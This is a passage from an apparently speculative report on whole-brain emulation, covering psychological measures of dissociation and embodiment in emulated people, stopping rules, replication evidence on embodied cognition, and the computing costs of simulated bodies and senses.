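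Presence questionnaires are less useful. *When Do We Feel Present in a Virtual Reality?* (2025) compared four of them and recommends two for measuring the feeling of being in a place, although people's answers varied about as much as the average difference those two detected. All four were barely sensitive to changes in embodiment, so a high presence score can't show that the simulated body is adequate. Similarly, in Roth and Latoschik's study, people who wore a headset averaged 5.32 out of 7 for general presence and people who saw their avatar in a projected mirror averaged 3.88, but the two groups felt about equally strong ownership of the avatar's body.

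Some items on presence questionnaires, such as "I was not aware of my real environment", also lose their meaning for someone who lives in the simulation.

### Measuring dissociation from hour to hour

The Clinician-Administered Dissociative States Scale (CADSS) measures how detached or unreal someone feels at the moment. Its usual version has 19 questions, each answered from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), so the maximum total is 76. Twelve questions cover derealization, five cover depersonalization and two cover gaps in memory. *Pharmacological modelling of dissociation and psychosis* found that these three groups overlapped strongly in people who had inhaled nitrous oxide (laughing gas), so the total is probably more trustworthy than the separate scores.

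A 19-question questionnaire is long for someone who has just woken up in a new body. In *Development and validation of a short-form (6-item) version*, Taujanskaite and Kamboj (2026) point out that a long questionnaire can disrupt the fragile state it is meant to measure. Using data from 229 healthy volunteers, they chose the six questions most sensitive to the effects of nitrous oxide, then checked them in another 80 people who had inhaled it. The short scores correlated at 0.88 or more with the full ones. Six questions take about a minute, so a tester could repeat them every hour without tiring the person.

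Researchers have validated the short version only for drug effects in healthy people. Nitrous oxide also changes how people feel within minutes, whereas a person whose feelings faded over a year might never score high. According to *Cross-validation of the ego dissolution scale*, the CADSS also has eight items that an observer fills in, which partly protects against false answers. But an observer of an emulation would be watching a face and posture that the body simulator had partly produced.

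### Tests that don't rely on the person's word

Proprioceptive drift is the shift in where people think their hand is after the rubber hand illusion. In *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012) measured it by laying a ruler across the box that covered the person's hands and asking which number was above the hidden index finger. They moved the ruler between trials so that people couldn't repeat an earlier answer. People have drifted if they place the finger nearer the rubber hand after matching strokes than after mismatched ones.

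Measuring drift, the shift in where people feel their own hand to be, is a poor substitute for asking them whether the rubber hand feels like theirs. Eight of the 15 people with paralysed legs but normal feeling in their hands said that it did, yet showed no drift. Among healthy people, ten of 16 reported the feeling and showed drift. An environment simulator could easily supply a false hand for this test, but the result would mainly show whether the emulated person combines sight, touch and position sense as they did before the scan.

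Engineers might learn more from a simpler test. Lenggenhager and colleagues also asked people to locate their hidden finger several times without inducing an illusion. Those whose answers were more scattered tended to score higher for depersonalization (a correlation of 0.47). If an emulated woman's answers were much more scattered than before the scan, engineers would have reason to check the position signals from her arm.

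Responses to threat, such as sweating when a knife comes near a virtual hand, normally require skin and sweat glands. An emulation doesn't need either for this, because the brain emulator can record the nerve commands that would have made the glands sweat, provided it models the nerves involved. Peck and Gonzalez-Franco also cite experiments that needed only recordings from the scalp. When something threatened their avatar, people who felt strongly embodied had a larger brain response about 300 milliseconds later. Another brain response grew when they lost control of the avatar's movements.

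| Measure | What it needs from the body | Use in an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and agency statements | A way to answer | Good, with two of the dropped statements put back |
| Presence questionnaires | A way to answer | Limited, because many items assume a real world elsewhere |
| CADSS | A way to answer | Good for the first days |
| Proprioceptive drift | Touch and position sense in one hand | Fair, as a check on how the senses combine |
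| Sweating | Sweat glands, or the nerve commands to them | Good if the emulator can record the commands |
| Slowing of the heart | A heart that reacts | Good if the body simulator includes one |
| Brain response to threat | None beyond what reveals the threat | Good, with a recording from before the scan |

If an emulated person doesn't react when a knife threatens their simulated hand, the reason is hard to determine. They may not feel that the hand is theirs, may feel little fear of anything, or may have learned that the operators' knives never cut them. Testers should use threats rarely and only with consent, because repeated threats give the person a good reason to be anxious.

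The operators could also record every simulated neuron, which no doctor can do with a living patient. From this they could calculate what a scalp recording would show and compare it with the person's baseline. In Zubek's volunteers, a slower alpha rhythm went with slower recovery from deprivation, so a slower rhythm in an emulation would be worth investigating. But nobody knows which patterns among billions of neurons amount to despair, so the operators couldn't read someone's mood from even a complete recording. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, suggest that methods for interpreting artificial neural networks might one day work on detailed whole-brain models, though they call this speculative.

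A more practical approach would be to record the person's brain activity when they say they are frightened, bored or cheerful, train software to recognize the patterns, and then use it when they say nothing. Dishonest answers would cause the software to misread the person's feelings, so the most valuable training data would come from before the scan, when the person had less to lose by being honest.

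### What a high depersonalization score means

For symptoms that last weeks or months, psychiatrists often use the *Cambridge Depersonalization Scale* (Sierra and Berrios, 1996), which lists 29 experiences, such as "What I see looks 'flat' or 'lifeless'". People rate how often they have had each one in the past six months, from 0 to 4, and how long it usually lasts, from 1 to 6. The maximum score is 290.

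Migliorini, Dell'Erba and colleagues (2012), in *Italian (cross cultural) adaptation and validation of the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale (CDS)*, report that the scale's designers chose a cut-off of 70. At that cut-off, the scale correctly classified 75.7% of people with depersonalization disorder (its sensitivity) and 87.2% of people without it (its specificity).

Neither figure is the chance that someone with a high score has the disorder. That also depends on the base rate, the share of similar people who have it. Bayes' theorem combines the three:

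P(disorder | high score) = sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b))

Here s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the base rate. If 1% of a thousand people had the disorder, roughly as in the general population, about eight of those ten would score high, but so would about 127 of the other 990. Only 5.6% of the high scorers would have the disorder. If half of the thousand had it, about 379 of them and 64 of the others would score high, and 85.5% of the high scorers would have the disorder.

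A low score is informative when the disorder is rare. At a base rate of 1%, only 0.3% of people with low scores would have the disorder, compared with almost 22% at a base rate of 50%.

Someone who has lived happily for years in a good copy of their old body is probably close to the 1% case, so a high score should lead to an interview rather than alarm. If the interview were as accurate as the scale and its errors were unrelated to the scale's, a bad result on both would raise the probability from 5.6% to 26%. An emulation in an untested body might be closer to the 50% case. Engineers should then check the balance signals immediately after a high score, and even a low score should provide little reassurance.

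All of these percentages depend on how often people without the disorder score high, which is uncertain. *The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale* (2000) reports testing the scale on 35 patients with the disorder, 22 with anxiety disorders and 20 with epilepsy. The patients without the disorder may answer differently from healthy people. In *Zoomed out*, a study of people in a COVID-19 lockdown, the average score was 49.3 and the scores were widely spread, so a fair number must have passed 70. If one healthy person in five did, and 1% of those tested had the disorder, less than 4% of high scorers would have it. Migliorini and colleagues found that a cut-off of 59 worked better in their 92 psychiatric patients, but none of them had the disorder, so that cut-off is for detecting symptoms, not for diagnosis.

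### Scales made for people with bodies

Eleven of the 29 items on the Cambridge scale are about the body, touch, taste, smell, pain or hunger. An emulated man whose designer had left out taste, smell, hunger and fine touch could truthfully answer "all the time" and "more than a week" to four of these items, scoring ten points for each. Three more such answers, perhaps about the size of his hands, would bring his score to 70 even if he felt real.

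Something like this seems to happen to people with spinal cord injuries. In the study by Lenggenhager and colleagues, 30 injured people averaged 41.1 on the scale and 16 healthy people averaged 22.8. Only three items differed clearly between the groups: parts of the body not seeming to belong to the person, having to touch oneself to be sure of having a body, and losing sensations such as hunger. A man who can't feel his legs may agree with the first item simply because it describes his injury. The higher scores may also reflect real detachment, and the total score doesn't separate the two.

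Testers could report the 18 other items separately, but nobody has set a cut-off for them, so it would be better to compare the person's answers with those they gave before the scan. The six-month period is also too long for a new emulation. Lenggenhager and colleagues shortened it to one month to cover only the time since each patient's injury, and testers could do the same.

A person's score can vary between tests even when their condition hasn't changed. If s is the standard deviation of scores in a population and r is the correlation between two tests of the same people, only about one person in 20 will change by more than 1.96 × s × √(2(1 − r)) through measurement error alone. The lockdown sample had a standard deviation of 35.9, and the Italian patients' scores correlated at 0.94 across two tests 15 days apart. With those values, a change of more than about 24 points probably reflects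 a real change in the person. But a Spanish translation had a correlation of only 0.39, which would raise the limit to 78 points and make the scale nearly useless for following one person. Testing the person repeatedly before the scan would show which limit is closer to correct for them.

### Starting copies from one saved state

Emulations would allow an experiment that is impossible with living people. Suppose engineers want to know whether a simulated heart that reacts to fear affects a person's mood. They save an emulation's state after a good month, start 20 copies from it, and give 10 copies a reacting heart and 10 a heart that beats steadily. Everything else stays the same, and neither the copies nor the testers know which heart each copy has. After a week, the testers compare the two groups' moods.

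A psychologist who tests one living person before and after a change can't easily separate the effect of the change from the effect of practice. If she compares two people instead, differences in their personalities can affect the results. The copies have had the same practice and started with the same personality, memories and mood, so a consistent difference between the groups must come from the heart or from chance.

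Engineers would need several copies in each group to measure the role of chance. If the program has no random element and the copies receive identical inputs, they will all think identical thoughts, and the engineers will learn no more from ten copies than from one. Small random disturbances, like those in a living brain, would make the copies diverge. The spread within each group would then show how much two weeks in the same body can differ by chance.

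Engineers who test many copies of one person have still studied only one person. Suppose the effect of a steady heart varies widely between people, with a standard deviation of B points, and chance adds a standard deviation of W points to each comparison between two copies. If the engineers study m people and make n comparisons for each, the typical error in their estimate of the average effect is √(B²/m + W²/(mn)).

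If B and W are both 10 points, a hundred comparisons between copies of one woman give an error of about 10 points, while ten comparisons for each of ten people give an error of 3.3 points with the same number of copies. The six men of Mars-500 reacted so differently to the same modules that B may well be large. If the engineers only want to choose a heart for this particular woman, though, they need to test only copies of her.

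The experiment may create suffering in order to measure it. If an emulation is conscious, each copy is a person who can be frightened or miserable, and ten of them get the heart that the engineers suspect is harmful. Running the trial at a hundred times normal speed would fit the whole week into about 100 minutes, so the copies could suffer for days of their own time before anyone noticed. Deleting 19 of them afterwards also looks very much like killing them, since they each remember the same childhood and have plans for next month.

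There are good reasons to run some of these trials. Each copy remembers agreeing to take part, which no child or laboratory animal does, and a week of mild discomfort for ten copies might spare many later emulations years of numbness. But the woman agreed before she knew what a steady heartbeat felt like, and the copies who suffer don't get the benefit. A copy must therefore be free to leave at any time and have its body repaired, whatever the original signed.

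Engineers should first learn what they can from headset users and from one emulated person who tries a change and can reverse it. If they still need copies, they should start with flaws they expect to be trivial, use as few copies as possible, and promise each one a life in a good body afterwards. They shouldn't start more copies than the project can afford to keep running.

### When the person hides a problem or can't see it

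An emulated person may have strong reasons to say they are well even when they are not. The people asking can pause them, replace their body or give their work to another copy, so complaining may seem dangerous. They may also have a reason to exaggerate problems, for example if reporting numb fingers is the only way to get better hands.

The best protection against false answers is to remove the reason for lying. Operators should promise before the scan that no answer will lead to deletion or unwanted editing, and give someone outside the project the power to enforce that promise. The emulated person should also be able to talk in private to a doctor whom the project doesn't employ. Before the scan, they could agree with a friend on a harmless phrase that means "I am not all right", to use in a later letter. If someone's answers don't match their behaviour, for example if they give cheerful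 ratings but have stopped playing the piano, it is better to ask about it gently than to accuse them of lying.

Slow change, such as gradually blunted feeling, is harder to catch, because a person who compares today with last month may honestly report no problem. Testing can miss it in the same way if each score is compared only with the previous one. If a woman's Cambridge score rises by half a point a month, consecutive monthly tests will never differ by close to 24 points. Only a comparison with her baseline will show a change that large, and even that will take about four years.

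The filmed conversations could reveal it sooner. Every year, people who don't know the dates could watch clips from before and after the scan and say in which she seems warmer, more curious or quicker to laugh. Unless her virtual face looked just like her real one, it would show which clips came after the scan, so transcripts and sound might work better. If the raters can reliably sort the clips into before and after, something has changed, though perhaps only because she has grown older.

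Operators could start the saved state from the first week and ask that earlier copy to judge the later one. The earlier copy could be an excellent judge because it would know from the inside what the person used to be like, but starting it would mean creating another person just to get an opinion.

### When to stop

Operators should write down their stopping rules before start-up, because people who have spent years on a project will find reasons to continue. Medical trials often have an independent committee that can halt them, and an emulation needs at least one independent person with that power, ideally a friend whom the original chose. The limits below are cautious guesses, and operators should use the person's own baseline instead where they can.

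| What happens | What the operators do |
|---|---|
| The person asks to stop | Pause at once, without asking for a reason |
| The person can't see, hear or communicate for more than a minute | Pause and repair the connection |
| Panic or severe pain lasts ten minutes despite reassurance | Pause and return to the last body that worked |
| Two hourly CADSS scores in a row exceed the person's highest baseline score | Check balance, touch and timing; pause if the third is no lower |
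| The Cambridge score rises 25 points above baseline | Arrange an interview with an independent psychiatrist |
| Low mood or loss of interest lasts two weeks | Treat it as possible depression and check the immune and hormone signals |
| Values or judgement shift without reasons the original would have understood | Suspend any work that relies on the person's judgement, but not their company or their pay |

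Each run should also have a time limit. Reasonable steps would be an hour, a day, a week and a month, with a review before each extension. A run that ends without an alarm justifies only the next step, because depression or blunted feeling could take far longer to appear.

Stopping should mean pausing the program and keeping its state. A paused person feels nothing and can resume once engineers have found the fault, but someone who stays paused forever has lost as much as someone who has died. Each pause therefore needs a deadline for the independent friend and the operators to decide what to do next.

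Human supervisors can apply these rules only if the emulation runs at about normal speed. At a hundred times that speed, ten minutes of panic would be over in six seconds, before anyone outside had noticed. A fast emulation would need a program that pauses it automatically, and a simple switch in its surroundings that the emulated person can use to pause it.

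## How much thinking depends on the body

An emulated scientist could feel well and at home in her simulated body, yet do worse research than she used to. Some psychologists and philosophers think that people reason partly with their bodies, a family of views called embodied cognition. If they are right, a crude body simulator could damage the abilities that a project wanted to copy. Several of the most famous experiments supporting these views failed to replicate in other laboratories, but other evidence supports them too.

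### What the strong and weak claims predict

Nobody disputes the weak claim that the body influences thinking, since people reason badly when they are exhausted or in pain. The strong claim is that some thinking consists partly of bodily processes, so a person who lost those processes could no longer think in that way. This claim is about perceiving and reasoning, whereas the argument that a working vat would be a surrogate body is mainly about being conscious at all.

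Clark discusses Lawrence Shapiro's argument that human vision needs a human body. People judge distance partly by moving their heads, which makes near objects seem to shift more than far ones. Shapiro counts these movements as part of seeing, just like the brain's calculations. Clark thinks this conclusion goes too far, because a creature with a different body and brain could carry out the same steps in a different way.

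Clark holds that thinking can extend into the body and the world but doesn't require any particular kind of body. He describes an experiment in which Dana Ballard and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. People kept looking back at the pattern, often once before picking up a block and again before putting it down. They seemed to look up the colour first and the position later, instead of remembering both. If a block changed colour while they were looking elsewhere, they usually didn't notice.

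Suppose an emulated mathematician has blurred vision and nothing to write on. If the weak claim is right, she will work more slowly and make more mistakes in long calculations, because she has to keep everything in her head. If Shapiro's version of the strong claim is right, some of her abilities will be missing or different for as long as she has the wrong body. On Clark's view, a virtual notepad would restore what she had lost if she could read and write on it as quickly as on paper.

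Some philosophers defend the milder idea that the brain reuses its maps of the body for other tasks. For example, the areas that control the fingers might help with counting. An accurate brain emulation would include those maps, so on this view a poor body simulator would do little harm at first.

### Famous findings and their replications

In 1988 Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students to rate cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths. Holding it with the teeth pulls the face into something like a smile, and holding it with the lips prevents one. The students thought the study was about how people with disabilities manage everyday tasks. Those who held the pen with their teeth found the cartoons funnier than those who used their lips. In *Registered Replication Report* (2016), Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories. Nine found a difference in the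 expected direction and eight found the opposite, which is about what chance would produce.

Strack objected that the new study had filmed people, which might have made them self-conscious. He then joined other supporters and critics of the idea in designing a larger test, which Coles, March and colleagues (2022) reported in *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*. In 19 countries, 3,878 people copied a smile from a photograph, moved particular facial muscles as instructed, or held a pen with their teeth. They also made neutral expressions for comparison. The main analysis included only the 1,504 people who showed no sign of having guessed the study's purpose and passed the other checks.

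Copying a smile raised happiness by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, and moving the facial muscles into a smile raised it by 0.40. Holding a pen in the mouth raised it by only 0.04, a difference that chance could easily explain. Medical Xpress' *Study shows that a posed smile can improve mood* (2022) suggests that holding the pen may require clenching the teeth, which people don't normally do when they smile. Nicholas Coles, who led the project, concluded that emotion must depend partly on bodily sensations.

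The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. People who pose a smile send commands to their faces and know that they are smiling, and either could lift their mood without any feedback from the muscles. An emulated person with a numb face would still send the commands and know about the smile. Even if feedback explains the whole effect, a numb face would probably make only a small difference to a person's mood. The experiment also didn't test reasoning.

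In the experiment most relevant to reasoning, published in 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from their body. People responded to "Art handed you the pen" faster when they had to move their hand towards themselves. This suggested that understanding the sentence involved rehearsing the action. If so, someone with badly simulated arms might understand such sentences less well.

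*A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) found no reliable effect in any of 18 laboratories. Among native English speakers, any average effect was probably no larger than about half a per cent of the response time, compared with 9% in the original. Glenberg and Kaschak, who ran the original study, both took part, so hostile or careless experimenters are unlikely to explain the failure. However, the team tested only one version of the task, and they note that their result doesn't affect the evidence from brain recordings.

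Power posing, standing or sitting with the limbs spread wide, became famous through a TED talk. According to *The inconsistency of p-curve*, Dana Carney and colleagues reported that it made people feel more powerful, take more risks, and have more testosterone and less of the stress hormone cortisol. The first study to challenge these findings confirmed only the feeling of power, according to *Investigating postures and movements associated with psychological arousal and valence*. Carney announced in 2016 that she no longer believed in the effects.

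A 2022 meta-analysis of 88 studies with 9,779 participants found that posture affected how people said they felt but not their physiology (FORRT, *Power Posing*). Effects on behaviour were less reliable and more affected by publication bias (The Conversation, *If you stand like Wonder Woman or Superman, will you feel stronger?*). Few of the studies included a neutral posture, according to the German science news service idw, so the difference may arise because hunching makes people feel weak. This is a small reason not to give an emulated person a body that can only sit hunched, although participants' answers may also reflect what they thought the experimenter expected.

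Experiments on warmth and weight have replicated even less well. In 2008 Lawrence Williams and John Bargh reported that people who had briefly held hot coffee judged a stranger to be kinder, and that people who had held a warm pad were more likely to choose a gift for a friend instead of one for themselves. Other researchers reported that people holding a heavy clipboard judged things to be more important or valuable. The table compares the original experiments with later, larger ones.

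| Claim | Original | Larger repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a pen with the teeth makes cartoons funnier | 92 students; difference of 0.82 on a ten-point scale | 1,894 people; 0.03 |
| People understand a sentence faster if they move in the direction it describes | 35 people; 155 milliseconds | 1,278 people; about zero |
| A power pose changes hormones and risk-taking | 42 people; both changed | 200 people; neither changed |
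| Holding something warm makes people more generous | 53 people; more gifts for friends | 861 people; no effect |
| Holding something heavy makes things seem more valuable | 40 people; higher estimates of money's value | Students at 20 universities; no effect |

Most of these experiments tested whether a passing bodily state affects an unrelated judgement, and the larger studies suggest that it hardly does. If cold hands don't make a living person think worse of a stranger, they probably won't have that effect on an emulated person either. But none of these experiments tested whether people use their eyes and hands as tools for thinking, so the results don't refute that idea.

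### Gesture, action words and exercise

People move their hands when they explain things, even on the telephone. In 1998 Jana Iverson and Susan Goldin-Meadow found that people blind from birth gestured as much as sighted people, including when they knew their listener was blind. They can't have learned to gesture by watching others, and at least some of their gestures weren't for the listener's benefit.

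Gesturing may free up memory. In a 2001 experiment, Goldin-Meadow's group asked people to remember a list while explaining how they had solved a mathematics problem. People remembered more of the list if they gestured. In a later experiment, the group taught children to solve equations such as 4 + 3 + 6 = __ + 6. Four weeks later, children who had learned to sweep a hand under each side of the equation still knew the method, while those who had learned only to say it in words had lost most of the benefit.

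Researchers disagree about how much else gesture does for the speaker. In 2022, Yağmur Kısa, Goldin-Meadow and Daniel Casasanto tested the theory that gesturing helps people find words, especially when they talk about space. They stopped some speakers from gesturing and found no increase in hesitations in nearly 8,000 phrases. Autumn Hostetter's 2011 meta-analysis of 63 samples did find a moderate benefit for listeners, mainly when the speaker was describing movement or space.

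An emulated researcher should therefore have hands that move when she talks, and colleagues who can see them. The hands probably don't need fine touch, since Ian Waterman gestured in time with his speech even after he lost touch and position sense in his own hands. A researcher without hands could still explain her work, but she might remember less while doing so, and her students might find the explanation harder to follow.

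The brain also seems to use some of its movement areas for language. In 2004 Olaf Hauk and colleagues scanned 14 people as they read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The words activated areas close to or overlapping those that move the tongue, fingers and feet. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argue that this activity may merely accompany understanding, much as a reader might picture a foot after understanding the word "kick". Some recordings show motor activity very soon after a word appears, which is harder to explain this way, but even early activity may not be essential to understanding.

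This dispute has little effect on the choice of a body simulator. The movement areas are part of the brain emulation, so they would respond to "kick" on the first day even if the person had no simulated legs. Years without legs might change the response, but people who have been paralysed for decades still understand the word.

Exercise has a more obvious way to affect thinking, because it changes the brain's blood flow and chemistry. A 2025 review of reviews led by Ben Singh covered 2,724 randomized trials and found that exercise improved general mental ability by 0.42 standard deviations, and memory and planning skills by about a quarter of a standard deviation each. But a 2023 review by Luis Ciria and colleagues, restricted to healthy people, found an improvement of only 0.22 standard deviations, which fell to 0.05 after they corrected for weak comparison groups and unpublished studies.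 The benefit to a healthy scientist is uncertain and perhaps tiny. An emulated scientist would get it only if the simulated exercise changed her brain chemistry, and a simple brain model would leave that chemistry out.

Walking may help people produce ideas. In 2014 Marily Oppezzo and Daniel Schwartz reported four experiments with 176 people, who thought of a greater number of unusual uses for everyday objects while walking, even on a treadmill facing a blank wall, than while sitting. The result needs to be tested in multiple laboratories, as the pen experiment was. But a virtual path takes so little computing power that it is worth providing even before then.

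### Thinking in a paralysed body

The physicist Stephen Hawking developed motor neurone disease at 21. By 1974, when he published his best-known result, that black holes give off radiation, he used a wheelchair and could hardly write. His colleague Kip Thorne described how Hawking learned to manipulate shapes in his head instead of writing long equations as other physicists did. Hawking also chose problems that suited this method, and students and colleagues did much of the written work. From the mid-1980s he could not speak, and he eventually communicated by twitching a cheek muscle to choose words on a screen.

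Hawking's career is good evidence that theoretical physics doesn't require much movement, but he lost his movement gradually and had years to change his methods. His disease mostly spares sensation, so he could still see, hear, and feel his body. An emulated physicist who lost her hands overnight might be unable to do the same work for a long time, even if she was as able as Hawking.

A car hit Brooke Ellison when she was 11, and she spent the rest of her life paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. She still graduated from Harvard, earned a doctorate and became a university professor. An injury as high as hers usually also removes most feeling below the neck, but her brain still received signals from her head, her blood and the vagus nerve.

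Famous paralyzed people are a misleading sample because those whose careers ended rarely get biographies. In 2017 Ashley Craig's group in Sydney found mental impairment far more often in 150 people with spinal cord injuries than in 45 people without them. But some of the accidents may also have injured the brain, and disturbed sleep and painkillers can impair thinking, so missing bodily signals may not be the cause. When Caroline Schnakers and colleagues tested people with locked-in syndrome, those whose damage was confined to the brainstem performed close to normal.

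Decisions don't seem to depend heavily on signals carried by the spinal cord either. Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily reactions, such as a tightening stomach, help people avoid bad choices. Nigel North and Ronan O'Carroll tested this in 2001 with a card game in which players gradually learn to avoid risky decks. People with injuries high in the spinal cord learned about as well as uninjured people. As with emotion, though, the vagus nerve and the blood could still have carried bodily signals to the brain.

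### People who never had the missing part

People born without arms can't understand other people's hand movements by rehearsing them with hands of their own. In 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza reported that five such people recognized and predicted hand actions as quickly and accurately as people with hands. This is among the best evidence against the strong claim, at least for understanding actions. Supporters of the claim could reply that the five had learned to use their feet as hands, and understood the actions that way.

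Missing limbs need not limit a career that depends on language and argument. Theresia Degener, a German law professor born without arms, has chaired the United Nations committee on the rights of people with disabilities.

People with Moebius syndrome are born with partly or completely paralysed faces. Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto found in 2010 that a group of 37 recognized facial expressions about as well as other people did. When Vannuscorps and colleagues tested 11 people with the syndrome in 2020, some recognized expressions as well as people with normal faces, but others did worse. The syndrome often affects eye movements and vision, which may explain the poorer results. A person evidently can learn to read faces without being able to copy them. An emulated woman with a stiff simulated face could therefore probably still tell when her colleagues were upset, though they could easily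 fail to notice when she was upset herself.

A few people are born without a cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that coordinates movement and contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. In 2015 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman without one who had first walked at seven, and who still walked unsteadily and slurred her speech. She was married and had a daughter, and her problems were mild to moderate for someone without a cerebellum. Others born without one have had much more serious disabilities.

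Damage to the cerebellum in adulthood can impair thinking and emotion. In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described 20 patients, many of whom had trouble with planning, abstract reasoning and spatial tasks, or whose emotions had become flat or inappropriate. The histories of people born with a difference are therefore a risky guide to designing bodies for emulated adults, because a child's brain can develop without a missing part, while an emulated adult's brain has developed with it and may depend on it.

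The cerebellum is part of the brain, so an accurate emulation would include it even if the body simulator was crude. But the cerebellum would lack accurate information about how the simulated body had responded. If it helps with reasoning using the same circuits that coordinate movement, years of bad feedback might affect both reasoning and movement, though nobody has shown this.

### Minds that never had a body

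In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. They define intelligence as having goals, predicting events, understanding causes and learning from experience. They think a program could do all of this in a purely digital environment if its symbols were grounded, meaning consistently connected to something outside themselves. As an example, they imagine a language model that earns money by selling software online, learns which methods work, and asks a human for help only with tasks such as bank transfers.

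Their conclusion depends largely on their definition of intelligence, because they count emotion and consciousness as features of human beings rather than of intelligence. They also say that intelligence can do without an intuitive sense of how physical objects behave, which they concede may require a body, but an engineer sometimes needs that sense.

A 2025 study by Qihui Xu and colleagues suggests what a mind trained mainly on text might miss. They compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were close to people's on qualities such as how emotional a word is, less close on its links to sight, smell and other senses, and least close on which part of the body it involves. Models also trained on images came closer to people on qualities related to vision.

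Neither paper shows how a human brain would cope with losing its body. A program that reasons without a body was trained that way, while a person's brain spent decades learning with one. But an emulated botanist would at least remember what moss feels like, and could use that knowledge for years without touching any.

### Work that would survive and work that would suffer

Work that relies on language and symbols would probably suffer least from a poor simulated body. An emulated scientist who can see a page clearly and write quickly should still be able to program, prove theorems, check other people's arguments and edit papers. Long calculations would suffer first if she had no fast way to write and look things up, so giving her a better notepad should take priority over giving her better simulated skin.

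Work that depends on judging real objects would suffer more. A surgeon with coarse touch can't feel how firmly to pull a thread, and a chemist might misjudge how hard to turn a tap. They could still explain what they used to do, but their skills might fade, and they would struggle to learn new ones. Designing a machine or imagining how a molecule folds is harder to classify. Hawking's mental geometry suggests a person can do much of this work without hands, but people differ greatly in how well they can picture things.

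Teaching and leading a research group would also be harder, because colleagues would see fewer gestures and might misread a stiff face. Any job would be harder if controlling the body took up the person's attention, as it takes up Waterman's.

These predictions apply mainly to work the person could do before the scan. To find out whether she can still learn, testers should give her an unfamiliar branch of mathematics to study for a month and compare her progress with how quickly she learned similar material in her own body.

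## Running emulated researchers with fewer senses to save computing

An emulated mathematician could do much of her work with a clear page and a fast way to write. A project short of computing power might therefore give her only an interface such as text and a simulated hand, and leave out the rest of her body and surroundings. By Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates, this would save about 0.05% of the computing power needed to run her. It would save a large share only if engineers could run her brain with about a thousandth of the computing power.

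### What a body and a world would cost

Engineers measure computing speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. Each operation is a step such as an addition or multiplication. One TFLOPS is a trillion (10¹²) FLOPS.

Sandberg and Bostrom based their estimate of the computing needed to simulate the body on a 2005 simulation that modeled 30 arm and shoulder muscles as soft tissue. A processor running a few billion operations per second took 240 seconds to compute each frame. They multiplied by 20 to cover the body's 600 or so muscles and arrived at roughly a hundred TFLOPS, but they don't give a frame rate. If the processor ran five billion operations per second, one frame of the whole body would take 240 × 5 × 10⁹ × 20 = 2.4 × 10¹³ operations. A hundred TFLOPS would then produce only about four frames per second, and smooth movement at 24 frames per second would require nearly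 600 TFLOPS.

The 2008 roadmap takes its figure for sight from McGuigan's *Graphics Turing Test*, which estimated the computing power needed to draw an interactive scene that people can't tell from a real one. McGuigan started from a film of the Parthenon that looked real even to graphics professionals. A single processor had taken two hours to compute each frame, so 30 frames a second would take 7,200 × 30 = 216,000 such processors. Their combined peak speed would be 1,037 TFLOPS, but McGuigan assumed they would run at half that, or 518 TFLOPS. The roadmap quotes the two numbers as a range, but both are speeds for the same processors. McGuigan left out depth vision and suggested that people taking the test could wear an eyepatch.

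Simulating every vibration of the air in a two-metre cube takes up to 16 TFLOPS. The computation grows with volume, so a living room of 50 cubic metres would take about 100 TFLOPS. Tracing the paths of sound, as graphics programs trace light, should take far less computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a fairly simple model to be enough for smell, and estimated that convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred TFLOPS. A round figure for body and surroundings together is 500 TFLOPS, or 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS.

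### What newer software changes

Simulating soft bodies now takes much less computing than it used to. In *RLMuscle*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated 194 soft muscles across a whole body in 18 milliseconds per frame on one gaming graphics card. At 24 frames a second, this keeps the card busy less than half the time. The card's peak speed is about 80 TFLOPS, so the muscles use the equivalent of about 35 TFLOPS.

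This comparison makes the new software look better than it should, because its muscles are coarser. It divides each muscle into about 2,400 small blocks on average, compared with about 33,000 in the 2005 simulation. Li and colleagues also built it for animation. The bones move the soft muscles, but the soft muscles don't move the bones, and neighbouring muscles can overlap slightly.

An emulated person may not need simulated soft muscle tissue, because muscles simplified to lines provide roughly the lengths and forces that the body's sensors respond to. Li and colleagues calculate the body's movement with 284 such lines and add the soft tissue afterwards. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) describes a whole-body muscle model that runs entirely on a graphics processor.

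According to *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026), training software to control a detailed body usually takes days or weeks, because it has to practise for millions of steps. But an emulated person's body would only have to keep up with one brain. Faster simulation does lose some accuracy. *Beyond Kinematics* (2026) notes that the physics engine MuJoCo treats tendons as completely inelastic. Real tendons stretch under load, so a muscle in such a model would change length by slightly the wrong amount and send the brain slightly wrong signals.

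The estimate for sight could be too low. McGuigan (2008), in *Toward the Graphics Turing Scale on a Blue Gene Supercomputer*, doesn't give the Parthenon film's resolution, but it may have had about two million pixels per frame, like ordinary digital cinema. An emulated person's view would need about 39 million, even with full detail only near the centre of gaze. McGuigan found that a single processor took about 16 times as long to draw 16 times as many pixels. If that scaling holds, sight could take 10,000 TFLOPS. In the same test, 6,144 processors took 2.64 seconds to draw one large picture of a molecule, about 80 times as long as 30 frames a second allows.

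Today's graphics cards avoid most of this work by tracing only a few rays of light per pixel and cleaning up the result with a neural network, which lets a single card run games with realistic lighting. Nobody seems to have worked out how much computing a fully convincing view would need with these methods, so the estimate of 500 TFLOPS could be much too high or much too low.

### The body's share of the total

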